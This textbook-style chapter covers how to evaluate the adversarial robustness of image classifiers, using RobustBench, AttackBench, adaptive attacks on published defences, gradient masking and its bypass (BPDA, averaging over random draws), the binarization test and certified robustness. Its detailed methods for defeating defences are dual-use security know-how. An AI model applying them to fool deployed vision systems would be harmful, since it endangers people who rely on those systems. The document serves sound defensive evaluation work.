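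The bracket equals 1 if the network still gives the correct label and 0 otherwise, so a picture counts only if it withstands every attack.

Suppose another network classifies 940 of 1,000 pictures correctly. Attack A makes it misclassify 350 of these, and attack B makes it misclassify 330. Both attacks succeed on 280 of the same pictures, so together they cause errors on 400 distinct pictures.

| Test | Pictures still correct | Robust accuracy |
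|---|---|---|
| No attack | 940 | 94.0% |
| A alone | 590 | 59.0% |
| B alone | 610 | 61.0% |
| A and B | 540 | 54.0% |

An assessor who reported only the stronger attack would claim a robust accuracy of 59.0%, and one who averaged the two would claim 60.0%. Both figures are too high, because B found adversarial examples for 50 of the pictures that survived A. The same thing happens with real networks. On one defence in Croce and Hein's tests, the strongest single attack left 31.19% and all four together left 29.35%.

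The 1,000 pictures are also only a sample of those the network could meet. The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.54\times0.46}{1000}}\approx0.031$$

or about 3 percentage points either way. The figure for a much larger set of similar pictures, under the same two attacks, would probably lie between 51% and 57%. A rival network with 56% on a different 1,000 pictures would not be clearly better. With the 10,000 pictures of the CIFAR-10 test set, the margin shrinks to about 1 point.

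Testing on more pictures does not account for attacks that the assessor did not run. A third attack can lower the 54.0% but never raise it, so the figure is an upper bound on the network's robustness on those pictures, and no formula gives the gap between this bound and the true value. Only a proof can supply a lower bound. One CIFAR-10 network has an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack and a proven lower bound of 32.24%, so its true robust accuracy on the test set is known to within half a point. For most networks, the lower bound is missing or far too low to be informative.

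### RobustBench

A shared test makes it possible to rank networks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) provides a public leaderboard and a library for downloading many of the ranked networks. It covers CIFAR-10, the similar but harder CIFAR-100 (100 labels), and ImageNet. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 for both CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet, and CIFAR-10 also has an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. A separate ranking uses accidental damage such as blur and snow, and averages results over many kinds and levels of damage because no attacker is looking for the worst case.

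A new entry needs a publicly available paper and the file with the network's parameters, which the entrants may share privately so that the organisers can run the test themselves. Entrants who keep the file back can get a temporary place marked "unverified". The rules exclude three kinds of defence:

- **Networks whose gradient is generally zero.** Rounding the input has this effect, since a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value as it was.
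- **Networks with random components.** These can give different labels for the same picture, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes.
- **Networks that run an optimisation for each input.** Computing a gradient through that process is very difficult or extremely expensive.

Croce and colleagues argue that such defences often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness, and that no standard test for them is reliable. They accept that the exclusions may bias the ranking and promise to lift them if better tests appear. Until then, the exclusions considerably limit what the ranking covers. The rules seem to exclude PixelDefend, which searches for a more normal-looking picture before classifying, as well as every defence with random layers. A detector also gets no credit for refusing to answer, because the ranking counts correct labels. An assessor whose supplier uses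 one of these defences will find nothing comparable on the leaderboard.

The organisers also built a warning into AutoAttack that appears when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the gradient attacks' result. Carlini and colleagues treat that as a sign of a poor white-box attack. The organisers added the warning after testing a network whose robust accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack but fell to 7.40% when they gave Square Attack 30 random starts instead of one. The leaderboard therefore has two columns, one for the AutoAttack result and one for the lowest result from any test, labelled the best known robust accuracy.

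### The ranking in 2026

On 2 April 2026, a 2024 network trained using 300 million synthetic images led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking at 8/255, with a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The network from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, which set the standard in 2017, scored 44.04%. The highest score on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking was 42.66% on 3 April. All 98 defended networks in the CIFAR-10 ranking date from 2024 or earlier, so it may not include the best network that exists.

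Which network leads depends on the column. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, names MeanSparse as the most robust, with 75.28%. MeanSparse is a component that engineers add to a network after training, and here they added it to the network in first place. The 75.28% comes from AutoAttack alone. An attack adjusted to the added component lowers it to 73.10%. The same reversal happened each time MeanSparse went onto a high-ranking network:

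| Original network | Robust accuracy without MeanSparse | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, first place | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, fourth place | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, first place | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The component seems to add between 1 and 2 points under AutoAttack, but under the adjusted attack all three networks do slightly worse than they did without it. Another defence would have ranked fifth on CIFAR-10 with its AutoAttack accuracy of 71.28%. It ranks sixteenth because adversarial examples computed on the network it was built from lowered its accuracy to 64.20%.

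The ranking carries over only partly to stronger attacks. For 16 of the 98 CIFAR-10 networks, the best known attack gives a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack does. The difference is less than 0.4 points for twelve of them, but between 2 and 11 points for the other four. The unchanged figures for the remaining 82 are weaker evidence than they seem, because stronger attacks may have failed or may never have been tried. Scionis and colleagues found that the order on CIFAR-10 also depends on the budget. An assessor can reasonably trust a 20-point lead on this leaderboard, but not a one-point lead.

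Robust accuracy also doesn't show how much accuracy a defended network loses on unaltered pictures. Bunzel compared 186 ranked networks with undefended ones. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the defended networks were on average 12.0 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures than the best undefended network, which classifies 99.5% correctly. For the ten most robust networks, the gap was 5.9 points. The top-ranked network classifies 93.7% correctly, so it makes more than twelve times as many errors on these pictures as the best undefended network.

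That comparison is rather harsh, because the best undefended network also has a different design. When Bunzel matched each network with an undefended one of the same or a similar design, the average loss fell to 7.6 points. The leaderboard's own undefended network scores 94.78% on unaltered pictures and 0.0% under attack. Compared with that network, the leader appears to lose only one point, but it is much larger and had far more training data. None of these comparisons is obviously right for a carmaker, which would have to compare the defended classifier with the one it would otherwise install and then consider how often anyone will attack.

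### Testing the attacks themselves

Most assessors take their attack programs from software toolboxes such as Foolbox, CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), each of which provides many attacks through a common interface. Toolboxes make attacks easy to run, but an attack can still perform poorly.

*AttackBench* ranks attacks against a fixed set of networks, the reverse of the usual test. It covers 20 attacks in 102 versions, taken from six toolboxes and the inventors' own code. Each attack gets at most 2,000 passes through the network per picture, counting both those that compute an output and those that compute a gradient. The benchmark keeps the best adversarial example found during the attack, whereas many attack programs return only the last one. If an attack needs a fixed budget, the benchmark searches for the smallest budget at which it succeeds.

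The results form a curve of robust accuracy against budget, and a stronger attack leaves a smaller area under it. For comparison, the benchmark takes the smallest change that any attack found for each picture and treats these as the work of one ideal attack. The score of an attack is

$$\xi=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A_{\text{ideal}}}$$

Here ρ is the accuracy on unaltered images, ε₀ is the budget at which the ideal attack makes the network misclassify every image, and *A* is the area under each curve up to ε₀. Suppose ρ is 0.90 and ε₀ is 0.10, so that ρε₀ is 0.090. If the area is 0.030 for the ideal attack and 0.036 for the tested attack, the score is 0.054/0.060, or 90%. The final ranking is based on each attack's average score over five networks for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet.

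For ℓ∞ changes on CIFAR-10, APGD with targets scored highest at 97.6%, and plain APGD scored 97.5%. BIM, an older relative of PGD, reached 94.6%, and FGSM 62.9%. None of the winning attacks used a fixed step size, and nearly all the leading ones used only the gradient's direction, not its length. This finding, by a different team using a different measure, supports Croce and Hein's diagnosis. No attack scored 100%, so even the best one missed some smaller changes that others found, which is a good reason to combine attacks.

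The toolboxes differed a great deal. The weak version of APGD in the comparison by Cinà and colleagues came from ART, which by default starts the attack from five random points instead of one and so uses up the allowance before trying smaller budgets. Using five starts is not a mistake in itself, and might even help without the cap. The inventors' own code is not always the strongest either. On ImageNet, their version of APGD scored 39.1% for ℓ∞ changes, while the one in the toolbox AdvLib scored 97.0%. The benchmark's team noticed that the original used cross-entropy while AdvLib used the DLR loss.

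They also found programming errors, such as a Foolbox attack that crashes partway through. One of their checks, which is easy to copy, is to run each attack with no limit on the budget. Every attack should then succeed on every picture, since the attacker could replace the whole picture. Foolbox's version of an attack called BB succeeded on only 42.9% of pictures in the ℓ∞ test. A reader could learn almost nothing about a network from a robust accuracy measured with that program.

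The scores depend on the cap of 2,000 passes, which penalizes slow but thorough attacks, and on the pool of attacks, since adding a better one would lower every other attack's score. AutoAttack's two APGD attacks can use up 2,000 passes on a robust picture before FAB and Square Attack begin, so the benchmark tests AutoAttack's parts under a tighter limit than AutoAttack does. The team also has an interest in the outcome, because Antonio Cinà is lead author on both the benchmark and σ-zero, the winner for ℓ0 changes. The code is public, however, so others can check the result.

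Assessors should record the toolbox, its version, the loss, the number of starts and the number of passes next to the robust accuracy, because these details largely determine the result and "tested with PGD" omits them.

### One ranking or 23 metrics

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness*, Guo, Bao and colleagues (2021) object that benchmarks such as RobustBench use accuracy as their only measure. Their framework has 23 metrics, some about the test data and some about the network.

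Three of the data metrics measure neuron coverage, or how much of the network the test pictures exercise. For each neuron (one of the units that make up a layer), the assessor notes the range of its outputs on the training data and divides that range into 100 equal sections. Coverage is the share of all neurons' sections that the outputs on the test pictures fall into. Three other metrics measure how visible the changes are. One gives a change more weight in a plain area, such as the red of a stop sign, than in busy foliage, where people are less likely to notice it.

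The metrics for the network include its accuracy without attacks, under attack and under accidental damage. Others measure its confidence, its internal structure or how near its inputs lie to the border between labels. Confidence could matter a good deal to a carmaker. Suppose the leaderboard shows two classifiers as equal, each with a robust accuracy of 54%, but the first gives its wrong labels with an average confidence of 55% and the second with 98%. If the car hands over to the driver whenever confidence falls below 80%, it will catch most of the first classifier's errors and hardly any of the second's.

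Guo and colleagues report that some defences with high accuracy under attack do badly on more demanding metrics. But it isn't always clear what a metric measures. They take high coverage of a neuron's normal range as a sign of a good set of test images, but high coverage outside that range as a sign that the network meets many unexpected inputs and cannot handle them well. The second figure therefore depends on the network as well as the images. Coverage also has no direct connection with the worst case, since a single adversarial example disproves robustness however few neurons it exercises.

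In the white-box metric, "adversarial accuracy" is the share of pictures that the network gets wrong, but in the black-box metric it is the share that the network gets right. Two laboratories that overlooked this difference could draw opposite conclusions from the same number.

The larger drawback is that 23 metrics don't produce a ranking. If two networks were equally good and the metrics were unrelated, the chance of either one winning on all 23 would be about one in four million. Real metrics are related, so clear wins will be more common, but an assessor will usually have to decide which metrics matter most. The framework supplies no general weights, and a supplier could pick whichever metrics make its product look best.

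A single ranking avoids that problem by leaving out information, some of it important. Croce and colleagues themselves found that robustness varies widely between the labels of CIFAR-10, and that under ℓ∞ changes it is much lower for "deer" than for most others. A traffic-sign classifier could likewise have respectable average robustness over 40 types of sign and almost none on stop signs. A sensible compromise is to fix the threat model, compare networks by robust accuracy, and choose, before seeing any results, the few additional figures that the system's design requires. For the car, those would be robust accuracy on stop signs, confidence when wrong and accuracy on unaltered pictures.

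## Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every network, regardless of its defence. An attacker who has studied the defence can design an attack for it, called an adaptive attack. Carlini and colleagues consider testing against adaptive attacks the most important part of any paper that proposes a defence. A defence can make an attack program fail without removing the adversarial examples the program was searching for.

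### How a defence can hide the gradient

Suppose the supplier of the invented traffic-sign classifier adds a step that rounds every colour value to the nearest tenth before the picture reaches the network. Both 0.53 and 0.5301 become 0.5, so the gradient is zero and PGD leaves the picture unchanged. An assessor who mistook this for robustness would report the same accuracy with and without the attack.

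The adversarial examples are still there. Within the usual budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, an attacker can raise 0.53 to 0.555, which rounds to 0.6. The network's input then changes by 0.1, more than three times the budget. Other values, such as 0.51, are too far from the next boundary to change at all. If the values are spread evenly, about 31% of them can cross a boundary in the harmful direction, and the average change is

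$$0.31\times 0.1+0.69\times 0=0.031$$

That is as much as the attacker could achieve without the rounding. Researchers call this gradient masking. The defence hides or distorts the gradients that attacks follow, so the attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced a way round it called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Let *g* be the rounding step and *f* the network behind it. The attacker computes the output with the real rounding step, but computes the gradient as if the step returned its input unchanged:

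$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

This works because rounding changes each value only a little. Every step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps than usual.

Randomness can also mask gradients. If a defence draws new random numbers for each input, the gradient for one draw may be misleading for the next. The attacker can get around this by averaging the gradient over several draws at every step. Ten draws were enough to defeat a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network.

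Other defences run a long computation on each input before classifying it. If each of 100 repeated stages halved the gradient, less than one part in 10³⁰ would remain. The attacker can use BPDA here as well, or search only among pictures that the computation leaves unchanged.

### Nine defences from 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed robustness to white-box attackers without offering a proof. Seven of them relied on masked gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one partly, always within the threat model that the defence's designers had chosen. The table shows some of the results.

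| Defence | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Randomly resizing and padding the picture | 32.8% | 0% |
| Rebuilding the picture, for instance from patches of unaltered ones | Over 60% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which searches for a more normal-looking picture | 46% | 9% |

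The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces a picture of a handwritten digit with a similar one from a network that generates pictures. The attack worked on 45% of the pictures. One of the six complete defeats is weaker evidence, because the method's designers had proposed it as a way to detect adversarial examples and told Athalye and colleagues that they did not intend it as a defence.

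Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for the two defences without masked gradients, both of which were forms of adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. Adding thermometer encoding seems to have made the network less robust than this, probably because the designers had trained it against too weak an attack.

In their own results, accuracy was 80% under the white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial examples computed on a different network, which is usually a sign that the white-box attack was poor.

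Athalye and colleagues also object to threat models that limit the attacker's computing power. They argue that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make the network more robust. This is convincing for an attacker who has a copy of the network, but it does not apply to the roadside attacker's limit of 500 queries, which comes from access to the car, not from computing speed.

### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

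Designers responded to such failures by testing more thoroughly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and bypassed every one. The designers of twelve confirmed the results, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

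No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences. The table lists what each one required. Percentages are robust accuracy unless the table says otherwise. The budgets differ, so the table can't be used to rank the defences.

| What the defence does | What the successful attack did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps only the largest outputs of each layer | Averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points nearby | 50.0% to 0.16% |
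| Rejects inputs whose scores change under random noise | Copied the scores of a genuine picture with another label | Detection rate from 71.4% to 0% |
| Scores each label with a model of how pictures arise | Copied the internal features of a picture with another label | Every attack on CIFAR-10 succeeds |
| Compresses the picture and restores it | Computed the gradient through the compression | 14.8 changed pixels suffice, against 15 with no defence (medians) |
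| Trains the network with a different loss | Aimed at the point that represents each wrong label | 24% to under 0.5% |
| Combines networks through an error-correcting code | Removed a numerically unstable step | 57% to under 5% |
| Combines networks trained to differ from one another | Took more and larger steps, then switched to another attack | 48.4% to 0% |
| Takes a vote among networks, some with coarsely rounded parameters | Averaged the networks' probabilities | 1.5%, against 13.5% in the original test at a larger budget |
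| Compares the transcript of part of a recording with that of the whole | Fooled the whole and three shorter parts at once | Median change of 46 units, against 41 with no defence |
| Mixes the input with other pictures | Included the mixing in every gradient | About 57% to 43.9% |
| Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture | Averaged the gradient over 40 random deletions | 35% to 15% |
| Gives each label its own adversarially trained detector | Targeted one label and its detector at a time | 30% to 11% |
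| Rejects inputs that react to noise or are too far from another label | Searched the line between the original and a confident adversarial example | 0%, with none detected |

Most of the original tests failed for simpler reasons than the defences might suggest. The test of the differing networks, for example, used only ten steps of PGD. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 50 steps lowered it to 20%, and 250 steps to 10%. Three repetitions from new starting points lowered it to 7%, and a different kind of attack, repeated a few times, lowered it to zero.

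Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the defence with a detector for each label to hold, and thought its designers had done everything right. But the designers had tested it with an attack that tried to raise the detector scores for all the wrong labels. An attacker needs to pass only the detector for the label the network outputs, so the attack used much of its perturbation budget on changes that did not help. Correcting the attack's loss function cut the defence's robust accuracy by nearly two-thirds.

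Randomness was the weakness of one defence, the model that scores labels by how pictures arise. It could misread an unaltered handwritten digit in 5% to 10% of repeated attempts, so an attacker who can resubmit the same picture doesn't need to alter it. If the error rate is 5% and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one error in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The failure of all thirteen defences does not mean that every published defence would fail. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, and included only one when they expected two to fail in the same way. They did not drop any after seeing the results. They also say that some of the underlying ideas may still have merit. For example, training on pictures with deleted pixels seems to have made the network itself slightly more robust.

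### A procedure for the assessor

Carlini and colleagues published a checklist of common mistakes in 2019. Its main items can be put in an order that an assessor can follow.

1. State the threat model. If the supplier cannot, there is no definite claim to test.
2. Attack the whole defence, including any step that cleans or rejects inputs, and use a loss that matches what the attacker needs. If the adversarial examples fool the bare network but not the full system, the attack has probably ignored part of the defence. The added part may still be easy to fool.
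3. Compare an attack that takes many steps with one that takes a single step. If the single step succeeds more often, the longer attack is getting stuck or has a poor step size.
4. Compare the gradient attack with attacks that do not use the defended network's gradient, such as random search or transfer from a similar network. If these succeed on pictures that withstood the gradient attack, the defence may be masking its gradient.
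5. Raise the budget. The attack should succeed more often, and with no limit it should always succeed. If it does not, the attack is faulty.
6. Double the number of steps. If the success rate rises, the attack had not finished.
7. Publish the settings, the code and the network's parameters. If another laboratory cannot rerun the test, mistakes in it are likely to stay hidden. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defences as attacking them.

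Suppose the supplier of the traffic-sign classifier claims a robust accuracy of 71% at a budget of 8/255, and an assessor gets these invented results:

| Attack | ℓ∞ budget | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 8/255 | 64% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 8/255 | 71% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 16/255 | 73% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 0.5 | 38% |

PGD does worse than a single step, which points to a fault at step 3. Accuracy also rises when the budget doubles, which shouldn't happen because the attacker could have reused the smaller changes. At a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey, so the network must give them all the same label. With 40 equally common types of sign, it could be right on at most 2.5% of pictures, so the supplier's 71% is evidence of a weak attack. Robust accuracy at 8/255 is at most 64%, and these results do not show how much lower it is.

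Designers can misread this kind of evidence. The defence based on error-correcting codes kept nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. Its designers cited the falling accuracy curve as crucial evidence against gradient masking, but Tramèr and colleagues recognised accuracy that high as a clear sign of masking.

Carlini and colleagues call the items on their list "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warn against following the list mechanically. A useless defence could pass every check, and some of the strongest defences known in 2019 did not meet every item. The comparisons in steps 3 to 6 can expose a bad attack but cannot rule out a good one. Step 2 matters most and is the hardest to check, because the assessor has to understand how the defence works.

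### Planting an adversarial example

When an attack fails, either the network is robust or the attack is weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, remove the first possibility by changing the network so that an adversarial example certainly exists. If the attack still fails, it is too weak. They call this the binarization test, because the changed network has only two labels. For each test picture, the assessor does the following:

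1. Draw random altered versions of the picture, some well inside the budget and some exactly at its limit.
2. Run them all through the defended network, but stop before its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer to give the inner versions one label and those at the limit the other.
4. Check that it separates the two groups perfectly, and skip the picture if it does not.
5. Run the original attack on the changed network.

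The original picture belongs to the inner group, so every version at the limit is an adversarial example that the attack could find. If *f*\* stands for the network without its last layer and *g* for the new layer, the changed network is

$$h(x)=g\big(f^{*}(x)\big)$$

Because *f*\* stays the same, anything in it that hinders the attack remains. The assessor also scales the new layer so that its scores cover the same range as the old ones, since unusual scores alone can stop an attack.

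To check that the test is not too easy, the assessor also tries about as many random changes as the attack made queries. If the attack succeeds on 97% of pictures and random changes succeed on 95% (invented figures), passing is weak evidence that the attack is strong. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version of the test, easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time, and then comparing the attack with random search.

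Defences that detect adversarial examples need two versions of the test. The attack must find a planted example that the detector misses in one version and one that it flags in the other. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version by luck but is unlikely to pass both.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, all of which turned out to be weaker than reported. Eleven evaluations fell short of the 95% pass mark. Two of those eleven defences had not been broken before. For the first, the original attack found the planted example for only 4% of pictures because a programming error let part of the network change its behaviour during the attack. After the researchers corrected the error and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted example, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from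 60.15% to at most 1%. The second was a detector whose designers had attacked only the classifier behind it. A new attack on both the detector and the classifier lowered robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two faulty evaluations passed the test. The first misused a sound attack by steering pictures away from the label the network gave instead of the correct label, so the attack sometimes corrected a mistake the network had already made. The test cannot catch this error because the modified network labels every original picture correctly. In the second evaluation, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy.

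An attack can also break a defence and still fail the test, as four of the improved attacks did by falling short of 95%. A failed test means that the reported robustness cannot be trusted, but it does not invalidate an attack that succeeded. The thirteen cases also do not show how often the test would reject a sound evaluation of a strong defence, because none of the defences was strong.

### Watching the attack for signs of failure

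The binarization test shows that an attack is weak but not why. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) monitor a gradient attack while it runs and look for six known faults.

| Fault | What sets off the indicator | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or the computation returns an error | BPDA |
| Noisy gradient | The loss varies by at least 10% among nearby inputs | Average over random draws |
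| Lost success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a harmless input | Keep the best input found |
| Unfinished search | The last ten steps still brought at least 1% of the total improvement | More steps or larger ones |
| Attack on the wrong target | The input fools a simplified copy but not the full defence | A new loss that includes the whole defence |
| Search stuck in a flat region | The attack fails even without a budget | A new loss |

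For the noisy gradient, the program computes the loss *L₀* at the picture and the losses *L₁* to *L_s* at *s* = 100 random points very close to it. The variation is

$$V=\min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\right|,\;1\right)$$

If the loss is 2.0 at the picture and differs by 0.5 on average at the nearby points, *V* is 25% and the indicator goes off. The rounding step in the traffic-sign classifier would instead set off the indicator for a missing gradient.

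The assessor checks for missing and noisy gradients on a small sample before running the full attack, because either would waste the computing time. After the attack, the assessor checks the indicators for lost successes, unfinished searches and wrong targets. If none of these is triggered and the attack still fails, the assessor runs it again without a perturbation budget.

Pintor and colleagues discovered two of the faults, the lost success and the flat region. They found the lost success in the PGD programs of four widely used toolboxes, Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. An assessor who used one of these could have counted a picture as safe after the program had found an adversarial example for it. The six indicators also cast doubt on the claimed robustness of six models from a widely used benchmark. The experiments covered more than 15 models for images, audio and malware.

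Four of the six remedies are fairly mechanical. The other two require designing a new loss, which Pintor and colleagues concede is hard to automate. They also warn that a network may not be robust even if no indicator is triggered, just as software that passes its tests may still contain errors. Their method works only for attacks that follow gradients. The binarization test works for any kind of attack but needs adjusting when a network has an unusual last layer. An assessor can use the binarization test to check whether an attack is too weak, and the indicators to learn why.

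Nicholas Carlini co-wrote the checklist, both studies of broken defences and both tests of attacks. Zimmermann and colleagues examined at least five of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, so the two sets of results are not independent. This overlap is less worrying than it would be for a survey or a forecast, because anyone can check whether an adversarial example works. But it means a fairly small group has decided which faults assessors look for.

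### Why an assessor needs a fixed test as well

Tramèr and colleagues believe that no automated tool will ever evaluate robustness comprehensively, because for any given attack, somebody can build a defence that stops it without being robust. AutoAttack, one such tool, had been tried on four of the thirteen defences they studied. On two of those four, it succeeded only partly, while their own attacks succeeded completely. It also cannot be applied directly to defences that reject suspicious inputs.

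Their argument is sound for an attack that is fixed in advance. It is weaker as a prediction about all automated tools, because a program that could read a defence's code and write a new attack for it would also be adaptive.

The result of an adaptive test depends on who runs it. For the defence with differing networks, a laboratory that stopped after the first correction to the test would have reported 26%, and one that stopped after 250 steps would have reported 10%. Tramèr and colleagues reported zero for the same network under the same threat model. A ranking based on adaptive tests could therefore favour whichever defence had attracted the least skilled attackers.

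Adaptive attacks are also not always stronger than a fixed set of attacks. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 to 47% in 2018. AutoAttack, a fixed set, later reduced the accuracy of the original adversarially trained network to 44.04% at practically the same perturbation budget, because better general attacks had appeared in the meantime. A fixed set can include all of these attacks and takes few resources to run.

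The two kinds of test fit together, since a picture counts as safe only if it withstands every attack. Suppose two suppliers offer traffic-sign classifiers with these invented results:

| | Fixed set of attacks | Fixed set and adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | 58% | 55% |
| Supplier B | 66% | 31% |

A carmaker who saw only the fixed test would choose B. The drop of 35 points suggests that B's defence mostly hinders standard attacks. A is the better choice if both received a comparable adaptive test. But if the assessor spent a month on B and an afternoon on A, A's 55% may be just as fragile.

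Laboratories can reduce this problem by agreeing on how much effort to put into attacking each defence and recording the attacks that failed as well as the one that worked. They also need a reason to stop, which is still a judgement but one that another laboratory can examine. Tramèr and colleagues stopped attacking the label detectors when doubling the number of steps and using ten random starts lowered accuracy by only one more point. The defence was also simple and showed no sign of masked gradients.

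Tramèr and colleagues want papers to concentrate on adaptive attacks and move other attacks to an appendix. That makes sense for a researcher testing whether a new idea works. An assessor choosing between products also needs a figure that can be compared across them, and should publish it alongside the adaptive-attack results.

Adaptive testing is no less necessary now. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them. Adversarial training still holds up, but it scales poorly to larger models. A supplier who claims a new method does better should expect the assessor to spend most of the available time on the adaptive attack.

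## Proofs of robustness and official standards

Even adaptive attacks give only an upper limit on robust accuracy, whereas certificates give a lower limit. A certificate is a proof that no attack can change the network's correct label for a particular picture while staying within a stated budget. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly and that have a certificate.

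### Bounding the output over every allowed input

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that the correct label's score stays ahead of all the others throughout the budget. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, express this as a search for the smallest lead:

$$\min_{x'\in S}\;\min_{t\neq y}\;\big[z_y(x')-z_t(x')\big]$$

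*S* is the set of allowed pictures, *z* a score, *y* the correct label and *t* any other label. The original picture is safe if the smallest lead of *y*'s score over *t*'s, across all of *S*, is above zero. A verifier has to cover every member of *S*, whereas an attack tries only some. The simplest way to cover them all is interval bound propagation, which replaces each colour value with the range it could take and carries the ranges through the network layer by layer.

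A tiny invented network shows how this works and why it often fails. Let *u* be the change to one colour value, from −1 (the full budget downwards) to 1 (the full budget upwards). Two neurons compute max(0, *u*) and max(0, −*u*), and the correct label's lead over its only rival is

$$\text{lead}=1.5-\max(0,u)-\max(0,-u)$$

Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the ranges guarantee only that the lead is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which is too low to prove that the picture is safe. But the two neurons can never both reach 1. If the verifier treats positive and negative values of *u* separately, one neuron is 0 in each case, so the lead is at least 0.5 and the picture is safe.

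Splitting the problem in this way is called branch and bound. A verifier that keeps splitting will eventually reach an answer for every picture, but each neuron that could be on or off may double the number of cases, so fifty such neurons can give more than 10¹⁵. The best verifiers therefore start with tighter bounds, which track how each neuron depends on the input, and split only where they must. For each picture, the result is a proof, an adversarial example or a timeout. Gradient masking does not invalidate a proof, because the proof does not depend on following the gradient.

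### A bracket around the true value

If certified accuracy and accuracy under attack refer to the same network, test pictures, distance and budget, the true robust accuracy lies between them:

$$R_{\text{certified}}\;\le\;R_{\text{true}}\;\le\;R_{\text{under attack}}$$

Melis and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to maximize the robustness a verifier could prove at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. Its certified accuracy is 65.08% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 68.39%, so about 330 of the 10,000 test images are neither proven robust nor successfully attacked. At 8/255, a second network has a smaller gap between the two measures, with 35.84% certified accuracy and 36.69% under AutoAttack.

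A low certified accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a network is fragile. The 2/255 network learned partly from another network that had gone through ordinary adversarial training. This other network keeps 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, but Melis and colleagues put its certified accuracy at about zero. It may well be the more robust of the two, though nobody can prove it. The estimate of about zero also rests on only ten images, none of which the verifier could prove safe within 1,000 seconds. Even if the verifier could prove a quarter of all images safe in that time, it would fail on all ten about 6% of the time.

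Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report a similar case in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, one network has a certified accuracy of 66.04%, with 6.58% of pictures timing out. A wider version has a certified accuracy of 60.28%, with 14.33% timing out. If the verifier settled all the other pictures, the true robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the first network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one. The ranking by certified accuracy could therefore be wrong. The wider network's 1,433 timeouts, at 1,000 seconds each, took more than 16 days of computing.

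The lower bound on a network's robust accuracy, from certification, and the upper bound, from attacks, must come from the same network. The highest certified accuracy at 8/255 in the comparison by Melis and colleagues is 40.39%, from a network with a special architecture, while the RobustBench leader keeps 73.71% under AutoAttack. The 33-point gap shows how much less robustness researchers can prove than measure, but it isn't a range for either network's robust accuracy.

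### A vote over noisy copies

Verifiers struggle with large networks because they have to follow every layer. Randomised smoothing needs only the network's outputs. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to every colour value, runs the network on each copy and returns the label with the most votes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if a label wins each vote with probability at least *p*, and *p* is above one half, then no change with an ℓ2 length below

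$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point below which a share *p* of a normal distribution lies. For σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

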